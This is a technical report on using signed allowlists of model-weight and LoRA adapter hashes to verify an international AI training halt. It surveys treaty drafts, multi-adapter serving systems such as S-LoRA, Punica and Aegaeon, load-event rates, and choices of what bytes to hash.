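# Allowlists of approved weight and adapter hashes for clusters that serve many AI models

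## What is an allowlist of weight hashes, and why would a training halt need one?

An allowlist of weight hashes is a signed list of the AI models that a group of computers may run. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. Before a server loads a model, a program computes the hash of the weights and looks it up on the list. If the hash is missing, the server blocks the model or reports it. Researchers have suggested that states use such lists to check one another's compliance with an agreement that halts the training of more capable AI but leaves existing models in service.

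The operator is the party that runs the computers and must show compliance; papers on verification often call it the prover. The verifier is the party the operator must convince, such as an inspectorate or a rival state. The registry is the maintained record of approved hashes that underlies the allowlist, and it has rules for adding and removing them.

### Two uses of the same chips

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step until its outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and leaves the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the two are hard to tell apart because they consist of the same basic operations at the level of the chip. Inspectors could stop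 training by cutting the power, and could easily confirm the cut, but this would also stop every service running on those chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It shows what a training halt might look like if AI services kept running. Its definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a run. The last column of the table shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would take to reach each limit.

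| Size of the run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | Up to about a week |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Report in advance; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only | More than a week |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Ban | More than about ten weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, on any model | Ban | More than two years |

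The times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues give the figures for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the one for 10²³ is scaled in proportion. They set a separate, lower limit for existing models because, by their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, which nobody can recall, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications to them.

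Any set of chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility and be monitored continuously. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a set of 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this limit, so the rule would cover practically every commercial cluster that serves large models.

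Article VII of the draft governs how those chips may be used. It permits on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of workloads, and reruns of declared workloads to check that they match. The notes to the article list existing versions of ChatGPT as a service that could legitimately continue. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. A company that wants to keep serving its models therefore has a strong incentive to produce good evidence of what its machines are running.

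### Why look at the weights?

Measurements from outside the chip are weak evidence if a state is determined to hide training. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could disguise training as inference with a modest loss of efficiency, for example by running it 20% slower. They are more hopeful about limits on communication. Inspectors would arrange the chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange in a big training run.

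*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, says that the outside connection might have to be as slow as one megabit per second to hold up against better methods of distributed training, and that operators would then need another way to load their models. At that speed, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take 13 days to arrive. A provider that switches models within seconds could not work like this unless each pod kept its own copy of everything it might serve.

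The weights give a more direct sign of training, because inference only reads them, while training repeatedly rewrites some or all of them. Scher and Thiergart list changes to the weights in a chip's memory as a possible indicator of training. They estimate that it could be ready in under three years, though they are unsure how to implement it and how reliable it would be. They also describe chips that occasionally record a hash of the part of the weights they hold, an idea that goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit.

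The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, so the verifier can compare those 32 bytes with a list instead of handling 140 gigabytes of weights. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, which matters to companies and governments that treat them as secrets. For large collections, a program can compute a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to many pieces of data. The program hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. Someone who holds only that root can check any one of 1,024 pieces with the help of ten other hashes.

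A list of approved hashes could support a halt in two ways. First, if an operator trained a model on a declared machine, the weights in memory would drift from the approved version, and hashing them again would reveal the difference. This requires checks while the machine is working, because a single check at loading shows only which weights went in, not whether the machine then started to train them. Second, a model trained in secret elsewhere would not be on the list, so no one could serve it from the declared facilities, where the draft would gather the vast majority of AI chips. This makes secret training less profitable but does nothing against a hidden data centre that serves its own models.

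### Small changes to large models

Commercial clusters also have an everyday reason to change weights. Many customers want a version of a model suited to their own task. Providers usually supply one by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a complete set of weights called the base model. The adapter changes the base model's behaviour. Nearly all adapters used on language models follow a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

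Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-Lora*, which describes a system for serving large numbers of these adapters, set out the formula. A model stores its weights in matrices. For a matrix W with h rows and d columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + AB

where A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than h or d. The product AB has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. But A contains only h × r numbers and B only r × d, which means that the adapter adds r(h + d) numbers to a matrix that holds h × d.

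If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072, or 0.8% of that. Developers typically adapt four matrices in each layer. In a model of about 7 billion weights, with 32 layers and matrices of this size, the whole adapter has about 17 million numbers and fits in a 34-megabyte file.

To catch training, a verifier would have to check the adapter's weights as well as the base model's, even though adapters are small. Sheng and colleagues note that LoRA can match the performance of fine-tuning that changes every weight. LoRA freezes W during training and changes only A and B, so an operator could train an adapter for days without changing the base model's hash.

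Training most adapters would also fall below the lowest threshold in the draft agreement, 10²² FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a run on a model with 70 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 24 billion tokens. An ordinary fine-tuning job uses far fewer tokens, and LoRA needs somewhat fewer operations per token than full training. A company could therefore lawfully train an adapter on unmonitored chips, without telling anyone, and then bring it to a monitored cluster. The draft's rules on training and on chip use do not set out how an inspector there would recognise it.

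An allowlist would close this gap by adding a duty that is not in the draft. Every adapter would need an entry before a server could load it, even if nobody had to approve its training. This would be a real burden on companies, but one argument for it is Scher and Thiergart's warning that a developer could split one large training run into many small ones to avoid detection. An unknown adapter might come from a harmless job or from part of a forbidden run, and its hash would look random either way.

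### Permitted models or banned models?

A blocklist, which lists banned models, would burden operators much less because they could load anything not on it, but a blocklist of hashes would be very easy to evade. An operator could change one weight of a banned model in its last decimal place. The model would behave as before, but its hash would no longer match the list. With an allowlist, the hash's sensitivity to small changes helps the verifier, because any altered copy of an approved model is no longer approved.

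A second argument for an allowlist does not depend on hashes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how to keep monitored chips from running models that could themselves carry out forbidden AI research. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but they find it hard to rule out one they have not seen. An authority could therefore never be confident that its blocklist was complete, and Scher takes this as a reason to prefer an allowlist. He also mentions a limit on model size. That would need no registry, but a limit low enough to be reassuring would probably exclude many of the large models that a halt is supposed to leave in service.

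Using an allowlist instead of a blocklist shifts work from the authority to the operators. Instead of the authority having to find every dangerous model, the operators have to get every harmless one approved. That would be a modest task if they served only a hundred or so unmodified base models, but adapters make it a large one.

### Why one hash per machine is not enough

The simplest case is a server that loads one model when it starts and keeps it for weeks. Such a server could use attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software the machine started with. The report contains measurements, which are hashes of the components the machine loaded. If those components include the weights, a single value identifies the model. The verifier compares the reported value with one approved hash and has good reason to investigate if the reported value changes.

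On a shared cluster, the expected hash would change all the time. The system that Sheng and colleagues built can serve thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor by fetching each one when a request needs it. Loading a model or adapter into a server's memory is a load event, and replacing one without a restart is a hot-swap. Ordinary hot-swaps would set off constant alarms if the expected hash covered all the weights in memory, but a hash of only the base model would let any adapter be loaded unchecked. Operators can also merge an adapter into the base model, storing W′ in place of W, which changes the base model's hash.

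A registry replaces the single expected hash with a set of acceptable ones. The server looks up each model and adapter in the registry when it is loaded, and the operator must then prove to the verifier that these lookups took place.

### Who has proposed it?

The idea has so far appeared mostly as a short entry in long catalogues of verification methods. Scher and Thiergart describe an "allow list operation stack", in which an international authority would certify specific uses, such as inference with Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on one type of Nvidia server. The authority would issue the exact code for each certified use, and AI chips would run no other code. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium and expect development to take two to five years. They rate the feasibility of the reverse approach, blocking operations typical of training, as low. They estimate that it would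 take two to fifteen years and note that it may be impossible.

However, their proposal is to approve code, which does not determine which weights are in use. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 70B has matrices of the same shape as the original, so the same certified program would run it. The authority would also need a hash of the weights.

Scher's 2026 proposal also restricts which models may run, but its list is meant to exclude models that are too capable at AI research rather than to tell training and inference apart. It might therefore exclude a model that was lawful to run under the 2025 draft. To find suitable models, he suggests filtering the training data, removing skills after training, training models to refuse AI research, or testing that they cannot do it, but he says all of these still have serious robustness problems. He ranks the list last in priority among his five mechanisms for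 declared chips, perhaps partly because the precedent he cites, digital rights management for films and software, has a poor record. Chips would also have to attest to a model's identity, which is difficult because the hardware and software involved are largely proprietary.

Harack and colleagues come closest to proposing a registry of hashes. They consider a rule that only models shown to comply with the training rules may run inference. The operator would declare the model's fingerprint and the identity of the hardware that runs it. In an appendix, they sketch a database of each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and the computation used to train it. They also sketch licences that unlock hardware for one declared use, and a record, kept by the hardware, of every model that has entered its memory. By their own account, the licences remain speculative, and they leave the database's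 make-up and location open. The appendix gives each model one fingerprint and does not discuss adapters.

Related proposals check models in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign certificates showing which model produced an output, and chips that refuse workloads that break the rules. One of the main challenges it lists is identifying weights that an operator may have disguised. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme without trusted chips, in which the verifier hashes all traffic in and out of the data centre.

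An approved-model list is not yet a standard part of treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the catalogues by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. Its table has rows for chip licences, approval before training, checks on cloud customers and licences for developers, but none for approved models. The table merges similar policies into broad categories, so some of the proposals could still include the idea, but the missing row shows that it is marginal in this literature.

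None of these works mentions a registry of approved weight hashes in force under any country's law. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the rules in three jurisdictions. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. All three approaches depend on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that none includes an independent technical check of those figures. The review does not cover every country, so a registry could exist elsewhere. The draft agreement, which no state has adopted, includes an "AI Technique Whitelist" that lists training methods rather than models.

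## How do serving clusters swap models and adapters?

One graphics processor (GPU) in a cluster may serve dozens of customers at once, each with a different adapter, and the adapters in its memory change as requests arrive. Any registry would have to keep up with these changes. The main techniques come from Punica and S-LoRA, systems that two research groups published in 2023, and today's serving engines build on them.

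### The path of a request

A customer chooses an adapter by name. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, the customer puts this name in the request field that would otherwise hold the base model's name. The vLLM documentation page *LoRA Adapters* uses the example of "sql-lora", an adapter for database queries. The operator assigns the name to a file, and the name does not depend on the weights inside.

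In *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a scheduler then receives the adapter's name and the prompt. It tracks the workload and free memory of every GPU in the cluster, each of which already holds the base model. It picks the busiest GPU that has enough free memory and is handling fewer than 32 requests, so that quiet GPUs can finish their work and the operator can return them to the cloud provider. The scheduler does not consider whether the GPU already has the right adapter, because copying one from the server's main memory takes only about 2 milliseconds.

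The GPU keeps generating text during the copy. It works in steps of about 30 milliseconds, each of which adds one token to every answer in progress, and the new request joins at the next step. For each request, the model first reads the whole prompt (the prefill phase) and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. It then writes the answer token by token (the decoding phase), reusing the cache and adding to it at every step.

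A GPU can run out of memory partway through an answer because the cache grows as the answer gets longer. Punica then moves the newest request to another GPU, which rebuilds the cache from the text so far and loads the adapter if it isn't already there. A single answer can therefore cause load events on two or more GPUs.

### Why adapters stay separate from the base model

A GPU has to read the base model's weights from its memory to generate a token, and for a single customer this takes much longer than the arithmetic. It is far more efficient to read the weights once for many customers. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of requests in a batch from 1 to 32, the time per step rose from 11 to 13 milliseconds with short texts and from 17 to 34 with long ones.

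LoRA allows customers with different adapters to share this work. For a customer's input x, the output splits into two parts:

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

All customers share W, so the server computes xW for the whole batch in one operation and then adds each customer's xAB separately. At rank 16 and a width of 4,096, computing xAB takes less than 1% as many multiplications as computing xW.

If the operator merged the adapters into the base model, each adapter would produce a different set of weights, and customers with different adapters could no longer share a batch. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of S-LoRA that merged one adapter at a time and switched to another when too many requests for other adapters were waiting. With a single adapter, merging was faster because it avoids the extra multiplication. With more than two, its performance fell because the GPU was underused during the switches.

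Merging still makes sense for an adapter with enough traffic to fill its own servers. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025) analyses records from an unnamed "Company X", where the top five adapters receive more than 70% of the requests. The paper points out that the company could merge these five and give them dedicated servers. A registry would then need entries for the merged models as well as the separate adapters.

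### Many adapters in one batch

The separate xAB terms are hard to compute efficiently on a GPU, which works best on one large, uniform operation. A batch of 32 requests may involve 32 different pairs of small matrices. Punica computes these terms with a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) for segmented gather matrix-vector multiplication (SGMV).

The server first sorts the batch so that requests for the same adapter are adjacent, and records where each group ends. The kernel then runs twice. On the first run, it fetches the matrix A for each group and multiplies the group's inputs by it, which at rank 16 shrinks each input from 4,096 numbers to 16. On the second run, it multiplies the result by B, which expands it back to 4,096 numbers, and adds it to xW. The GPU works on all the groups in parallel. In a test of this operation alone, 64 requests for 64 different adapters took 116 microseconds,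 compared with 37 for a single request.

Chen and colleagues report that Punica achieved 12 times the throughput of existing systems while adding 2 milliseconds per token. Those systems could batch only requests for the same adapter. With several adapters in use on a 70-billion-weight model spread over eight GPUs, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second and vLLM produced 21 to 25. The two performed equally well when every request used the same adapter, so Punica's whole advantage came from mixing adapters in a batch.

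With such mixing, one GPU can apply 32 different adapters in a single 30-millisecond step. To know which models a GPU was running, a verifier would need a log with up to 32 entries for the same moment.

### A large store of adapters

S-LoRA keeps thousands of adapters in main memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. The test machines had between 64 and 670 gigabytes of main memory, and each GPU had between 24 and 80 gigabytes. While the GPU works on one batch, the server predicts from the queue which adapters the next batch will need and copies them over in advance. The number of adapters on the GPU therefore depends on the batch size, and the total number the server can hold is limited only by main memory.

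The table shows how many requests per second Sheng and colleagues could serve on one 80-gigabyte GPU with a 7-billion-weight model and rank-8 adapters.

| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM with merged copies | HuggingFace PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

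These results are the basis for the claims that S-LoRA was up to 4 times faster than vLLM and up to 30 times faster than PEFT, a software library for fine-tuning. Neither vLLM nor PEFT was built to serve many adapters at once. At the time, vLLM had no support for LoRA, so Sheng and colleagues ran a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter. PEFT switched adapters between batches. The comparison with vLLM is out of date, since vLLM now serves many adapters. But by S-LoRA's own figures, going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced throughput by only about 5%, so an operator has little technical reason to keep the number small.

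### Adapters with no fixed place in memory

S-LoRA keeps the KV cache and adapters in a single pool of GPU memory, divided into pages of equal size. The cache grows and shrinks as customers' requests start and finish, and the system loads and removes adapters of different sizes. If the cache and the adapters had separate regions, one could fill up while the other stood half empty. The shared pool avoids this, but it would be difficult to inspect.

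Each page holds one vector of H numbers, where H is the width of the model. This size suits both the cache, which stores vectors of length H for every token in each layer, and the adapters, because an adapter matrix of rank R consists of R vectors of that length. A matrix of rank 16 therefore fits in any 16 free pages in the pool.

The 34-megabyte adapter from the earlier example fills 4,096 pages. Caching one token takes 64 pages, because each of the model's 32 layers stores two vectors for it. The adapter takes up as much room as the cache for 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Its pages may be scattered among those of several conversations, and after the server drops the adapter, it may overwrite them with the cache for the next few words of an answer.

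GPU memory under this scheme has no fixed adapter region that a verifier could hash. A hash of the whole pool would change with every token. To find one adapter's pages, the verifier would need the server's page table, which the operator controls. The hardware also couldn't protect the adapters by making one block of memory read-only, because the cache pages between them must stay writable. The base model's weights lie outside the pool, so a verifier could still hash them and the hardware could still make them read-only. An adapter is easier to check before the server copies it into the pool, while it is still in one piece.

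vLLM instead provides a set number of adapter slots on the GPU and, when they are full, removes the least recently used adapter. If a batch needs more adapters than there are slots, vLLM stops with an error. *LoRazor* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up adapters, tested vLLM with room for 128 adapters and a separate 32 gigabytes reserved for the cache. These slots would give a verifier a known place to look, although their contents would still change from moment to moment.

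*Toppings* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay from loading an adapter by computing the adapter's part of the prefill phase on the server's CPU while the adapter is still loading onto the GPU. The adapter therefore affects the answer before it reaches the GPU's memory, so even a complete record of that memory could miss an adapter that is in use.

### Loading while the server runs

An operator can give vLLM a list of adapters when the server starts. A program can add more later by sending the server a message with each adapter's name and file location. A similar message removes an adapter, and an option replaces the weights under an existing name, which is useful in reinforcement learning.

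The process can also be fully automatic, using a plug-in that vLLM calls a resolver. When a customer requests an unknown adapter, the server searches a local folder or online repository that the operator has chosen in advance, loads what it finds and answers the request. The sample code for one such plug-in computes the adapter's numerical identifier from its name, so a different file under the same name would get the same identifier.

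vLLM's developers advise against run-time loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. The feature is off by default. In vLLM's *Security*, they call it "not a secure operation" and recommend that only trusted administrators have access. The same page lists a command that updates the base model's weights on a running server, which the server accepts without a password unless the operator blocks it by other means.

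These warnings are about outsiders who might reach the server and load something harmful. Under a training halt, the verifier would also have to guard against the operator. The usual protections, such as firewalls and passwords, would not stop the operator, who counts as a trusted administrator and can switch the feature on.

Despite the warning, commercial products routinely include run-time loading. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which coordinates engines across a cluster, can load and unload adapters without restarting a server. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the files may come from a local disk, Amazon's S3 storage or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An operator can declare an adapter once, and Dynamo then loads it on every server with the matching base model. If the cluster runs prefill and decoding on separate machines, both sets of machines need the adapter. NVIDIA supports this fully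 with vLLM but still labels it experimental with SGLang, another open-source engine. It recommends keeping the loading interface on a trusted network.

SGLang combines techniques from S-LoRA and Punica. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes an option to copy adapters while the GPU keeps computing. Anyscale, a company that sells a platform for running AI workloads, lets customers choose a cloud storage location that servers fetch adapters from as needed. The operator would have to add a registry check to all these routes or close the ones without it.

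Settings on the server can also change what an approved adapter does. In vLLM, an operator can apply an adapter to only some of the matrices its developer trained it to modify. For certain models, the operator must also declare how the adapter file arranges its weights. vLLM does not check this declaration. If it is wrong, the server loads the weights into the wrong places and produces nonsense without reporting an error.

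### Swapping whole models

Adapters help only when customers share a base model. Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, a marketplace for many different models, has to swap complete sets of weights. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 models on about 30,000 of the company's GPUs. The least popular 94% received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs, because each model had at least one GPU reserved for it.

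Placing several models on each GPU helps only a little, since an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for at most two models of 14 billion weights. Another method is to switch models whenever an answer is finished, but answers take a long time. If M models each receive λ requests per second and an answer takes T seconds, the expected number of models with an answer in progress is

M(1 − e^(−λT))

In Alibaba's data, each model received an average of 0.037 requests per second (λ), and each request took about 17 seconds to serve (T). With 100 such models, almost half are busy at any moment, even though together they receive fewer than four requests per second. An operator who can switch a GPU to another model only after it finishes an answer therefore needs almost half as many GPUs as models.

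Aegaeon instead interrupts answers partway through. It saves the current model's KV cache to main memory, replaces the model's weights with the next model's, restores the next model's cache and continues its answers. Customers need not notice the interruption, because the GPU generates text faster than it has to be delivered.

Xiang and colleagues give an example in which three models take turns on one GPU. A running model generates a token every 0.025 seconds, but one is due only every 0.1 seconds. If each model runs for 3 seconds per round, it produces 120 tokens, enough for 12 seconds of steady output. The round also takes 12 seconds, with 9 seconds of running and 3 seconds for the three switches, so every token arrives on time.

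Switches have to be fast for this to work. Starting a standard engine with a model of 13 billion weights took up to 26.9 seconds, much of it spent setting up software rather than loading weights. Aegaeon keeps the engine running and changes only the weights and the cache. It stores copies of the models in main memory and can switch to one of them in less than a second. About half the switches were almost instant because the GPU had already fetched the next model while running the current one. The fetched weights first sit behind the current model's weights in the buffer, then move to the front. Unlike in S-LoRA, even the base model doesn't stay permanently in GPU memory.

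In tests, Aegaeon served 70 models with ten GPUs for decoding, hence the claim of seven models per GPU. Six more GPUs handled prefill, so the average over all 16 was 4.4 models per GPU. Each model received only one request every ten seconds. Under the strictest response-time limits, a rival system that kept its models in place did at least as well.

Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights each. The number of GPUs serving them fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Xiang and colleagues observed no disruption over 70 hours.

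### What would it cost to pin models to machines?

The simplest rule for a verifier would assign each model permanently to certain machines, so that every machine had one expected hash. For Alibaba's 47 models, going back to the old arrangement would take 5.6 times as many GPUs. Few operators would willingly accept this during a halt that also restricted the supply of chips.

Pinning models would increase a whole company's GPU needs by a much smaller proportion, because most of these models had little traffic, and popular models leave less idle capacity to save. If Aegaeon saved 82% of the GPUs that served the least popular models in Alibaba's data, it would free about 4,400 of the 30,000 GPUs, or 15%. The old arrangement also used far more GPUs than one copy of each model needs. The 19 larger models need four GPUs each and the 28 smaller ones need one, so one copy of each would fit on 104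 GPUs. Most of the 1,192 GPUs must have held additional copies, and a company that planned more tightly could probably pin its models with fewer, at some risk of slow service when demand peaked.

A rule could also pin a set of models to each server instead of a single one. In one configuration that Xiang and colleagues describe, a server reserves 640 gigabytes of main memory for copies of models, enough for about 25 models with an average size of 25 gigabytes. The operator could switch freely among those models and would need permission only to change the set. This should preserve much of the saving, but the verifier would still need evidence that nothing outside the set was loaded.

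Pinning adapters to servers also has a drawback. Jaiswal and colleagues found that demand for individual adapters shifts over a week, so a fixed assignment overloads some servers. Their system, LoRAServe, regularly reassigns adapters and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than S-LoRA with a fixed, random assignment similar to the one Company X uses now. Keeping every adapter on every server would make reassignment unnecessary, but they estimate that 500 adapters for a model with 200 billion weights would fill a terabyte of memory.

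LoRAServe also shows why checking adapters at the cluster's storage system would not be enough. When a server needs an adapter it does not have, it fetches a copy directly from another server's memory over the internal network. This bypasses the storage system, so only a check on the receiving server would record the load event.

### How often do clusters load something new?

There appears to be no published count of load events per hour for any commercial cluster that serves language models, but adapter counts are better documented. Company X had more than a thousand adapters in production in October 2025, with hundreds on each of its popular base models. *MinT* (2026) presents a system for training and serving very large numbers of adapters, in which a single serving process on four GPUs kept between 369 and 550 adapters in main memory.

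Research benchmarks are weak evidence about load events because their traffic is partly artificial. Sheng and colleagues tested S-LoRA on real requests from a website that offers about 26 models, treating each model as an adapter. Jaiswal and colleagues used a real record of 250,138 requests over eight hours, but it covered only five adapters, which they split into as many as 200 imaginary ones. In the *LoRazor* tests, all 128 adapters fit on the GPU at once, so the server would rarely have to swap any.

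The closest real figures come from Alibaba's image-generation service, which also uses LoRA adapters. In *Understanding Diffusion Model Serving in Production*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted 173,381 adapter updates and 50,460 base model updates. They do not state the period, but one chart shows hourly rates on a scale that reaches 7,500. Adapter updates took 4.6 seconds on average and base model updates took 22.6 seconds, far longer than in Punica or Aegaeon.

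*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 days of data from the same service, with 874 adapters and 27,415 adapter loads. That is about 48 loads per hour, but the true rate was probably much higher, because the study's main file contains 26,823 requests, whereas Lin and colleagues describe a dataset of 3.5 million requests from more than 300 GPUs.

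Both studies found that use is concentrated in a few models or adapters. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the most popular 5% of adapters accounted for more than half of all uses, and the median adapter appeared only five times. Servers can keep the popular adapters loaded, so most load events probably involve rarely used ones. Popularity also changes quickly. On average, more than half of the ten most requested base models dropped out of the top ten within 12 hours.

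Image services differ from language services in model size and request length, so these rates are only a rough guide. Aegaeon's example schedule suggests that the rate for language models could reach 900 load events per hour on one GPU, based on three switches every 12 seconds and a GPU that is always busy. A registry would have to handle anywhere from dozens of load events per hour to many thousands across a cluster.

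Load events can also come in bursts. When 16 requests for 16 missing adapters reached the *MinT* server together, it loaded the adapters one after another. The first was ready after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23.3 seconds. Much of the delay came from the number of separate tensors (blocks of numbers) in the files, which was 37,248 in one adapter. Packing them into 672 larger tensors made loading more than eight times faster. The packed adapter works exactly like the original, but its file has different bytes and therefore a different hash.

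## What exactly should the registry hash?

A hash identifies one exact string of bytes, but operators store and run the same model in many forms, each with its own hash. If a registry held a single hash for Llama 70B, it would reject most of the legitimate copies in use. The designers' choice of which bytes to hash determines what a check can detect and how many entries the registry needs.

### One model, many hashes

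Saving the same weights to a new file can change the file's hash. Many developers publish weights in the safetensors format, whose header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. According to docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the header may also contain free-form notes and end with extra spaces. Adding one space changes the file's hash even though every weight stays the same.

Quantisation changes a model's weights by rounding them so that each needs fewer bits. This saves memory and often makes the model faster. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and about 35 at 4 bits.

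Operators also split large models across several GPUs, usually by giving each GPU a slice of every large matrix. They can save the slices as a separate copy so that each GPU reads only its own part the next time the model loads. The sample script in vLLM's *Save Sharded State* does this for eight GPUs. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) describes a format that has at least one file per process and lets a program divide the model differently when loading it on another cluster.

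Some operators also compile their models. TensorRT, the compiler described in NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, times several versions of each operation on the target GPU and keeps the fastest. It saves the result, called an engine, in one file with nearly all the weights. By default, NVIDIA guarantees an engine only for the operating system, processor type, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it, so a cluster that mixes these needs several engines.

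The server changes the weights while loading them, so the bytes in a chip's memory may not match any published file. vLLM (2026) lists seven steps between a tensor's arrival and its final place on the GPU. The server fuses related tensors, transposes or reshapes them, selects the parts it needs, cuts them into slices and copies these to a temporary buffer. It may then quantise or pad them to suit a particular kernel before copying them to the GPU. AWS's *Checkpoint Loading Framework Capability* describes similar slicing, padding and fusing for Amazon's own AI chips.

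### Hashing the published files

The simplest choice is to hash the files as the developer released them. The software industry already has a format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

A signing program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It lists each file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest once. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's files don't change. To check a copy, a program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and confirms that every hash matches the manifest.

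*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues that one signature should cover all of a model's files. With separate signatures, users would have to collect and check each one, and the files could get out of sync. The signed manifest still lists a hash for each file, so a program can hash large models in parallel and users can check only the files they need. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of files. A program can also put the manifest into a standard form and compute one root hash from it, which a registry could use as the model's entry.

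NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, three months before the format's formal release. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool but still calls the feature experimental. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the tool can also record signatures in a transparency log, where nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

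These signatures show who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that an authority has approved it. CoSAI's scheme could also record approvals, because it includes signed claims that a model has a stated property. CoSAI's example is a test score, but the claim could also be "permitted under the agreement".

File hashes catch changes that a hash of the weights alone would miss, such as an altered tokenizer. But if the manifest covers every file, fixing a typo in the model's description changes the root hash and raises a false alarm. IBM's instructions for checking a model exclude version-control files, and a registry could also leave out other files that don't affect the output.

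A worse problem is that the check happens before the server makes its own changes to the weights. An operator could load the same approved 16-bit files on three servers and have one quantise them to 8 bits and another to 4. All three would have the same file hash but run different weights. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which proposes a format for signed records of individual AI answers, acknowledges this limit. The model hash in such a record identifies the stored files, not the form the server runs.

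Tsyrulnikov's proposal also shows that "hash the files" is an incomplete instruction. It allows a hash of a single weights file, all the weights files joined in order of file name, or a manifest. These methods generally give different results for the same model, so the record can name its method, and a verifier has to reject any method it does not recognise.

### Hashing the tensors in a canonical form

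A registry could hash the tensors inside the files instead of the files themselves. It would first convert the tensors to a canonical form, which is a fixed way of writing data so that equal data always gives equal bytes. Repackaging would then leave the hash unchanged. For example, the repacked *MinT* adapter would keep its old entry, as long as the canonical form undid the packing.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes joining all the weight tensors "in canonical order" and hashing the result or, for large models, hashing each tensor and computing a Merkle root. The paper does not define the order, and its formulas hash only the tensors' contents.

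The canonical form would have to include each tensor's name, number type and shape as well as its values, because the same bytes can represent different weights. The 16 bits 0011111110000000 stand for 1 in the bfloat16 format and 1.875 in standard half precision, and a 2 × 8 matrix can have the same bytes as a 4 × 4 one. The form would also have to fix the order of the tensors, the order of the bytes within each number, and whether related matrices are fused or separate. Model families name and arrange their tensors differently, so someone would have to write these rules for each family.

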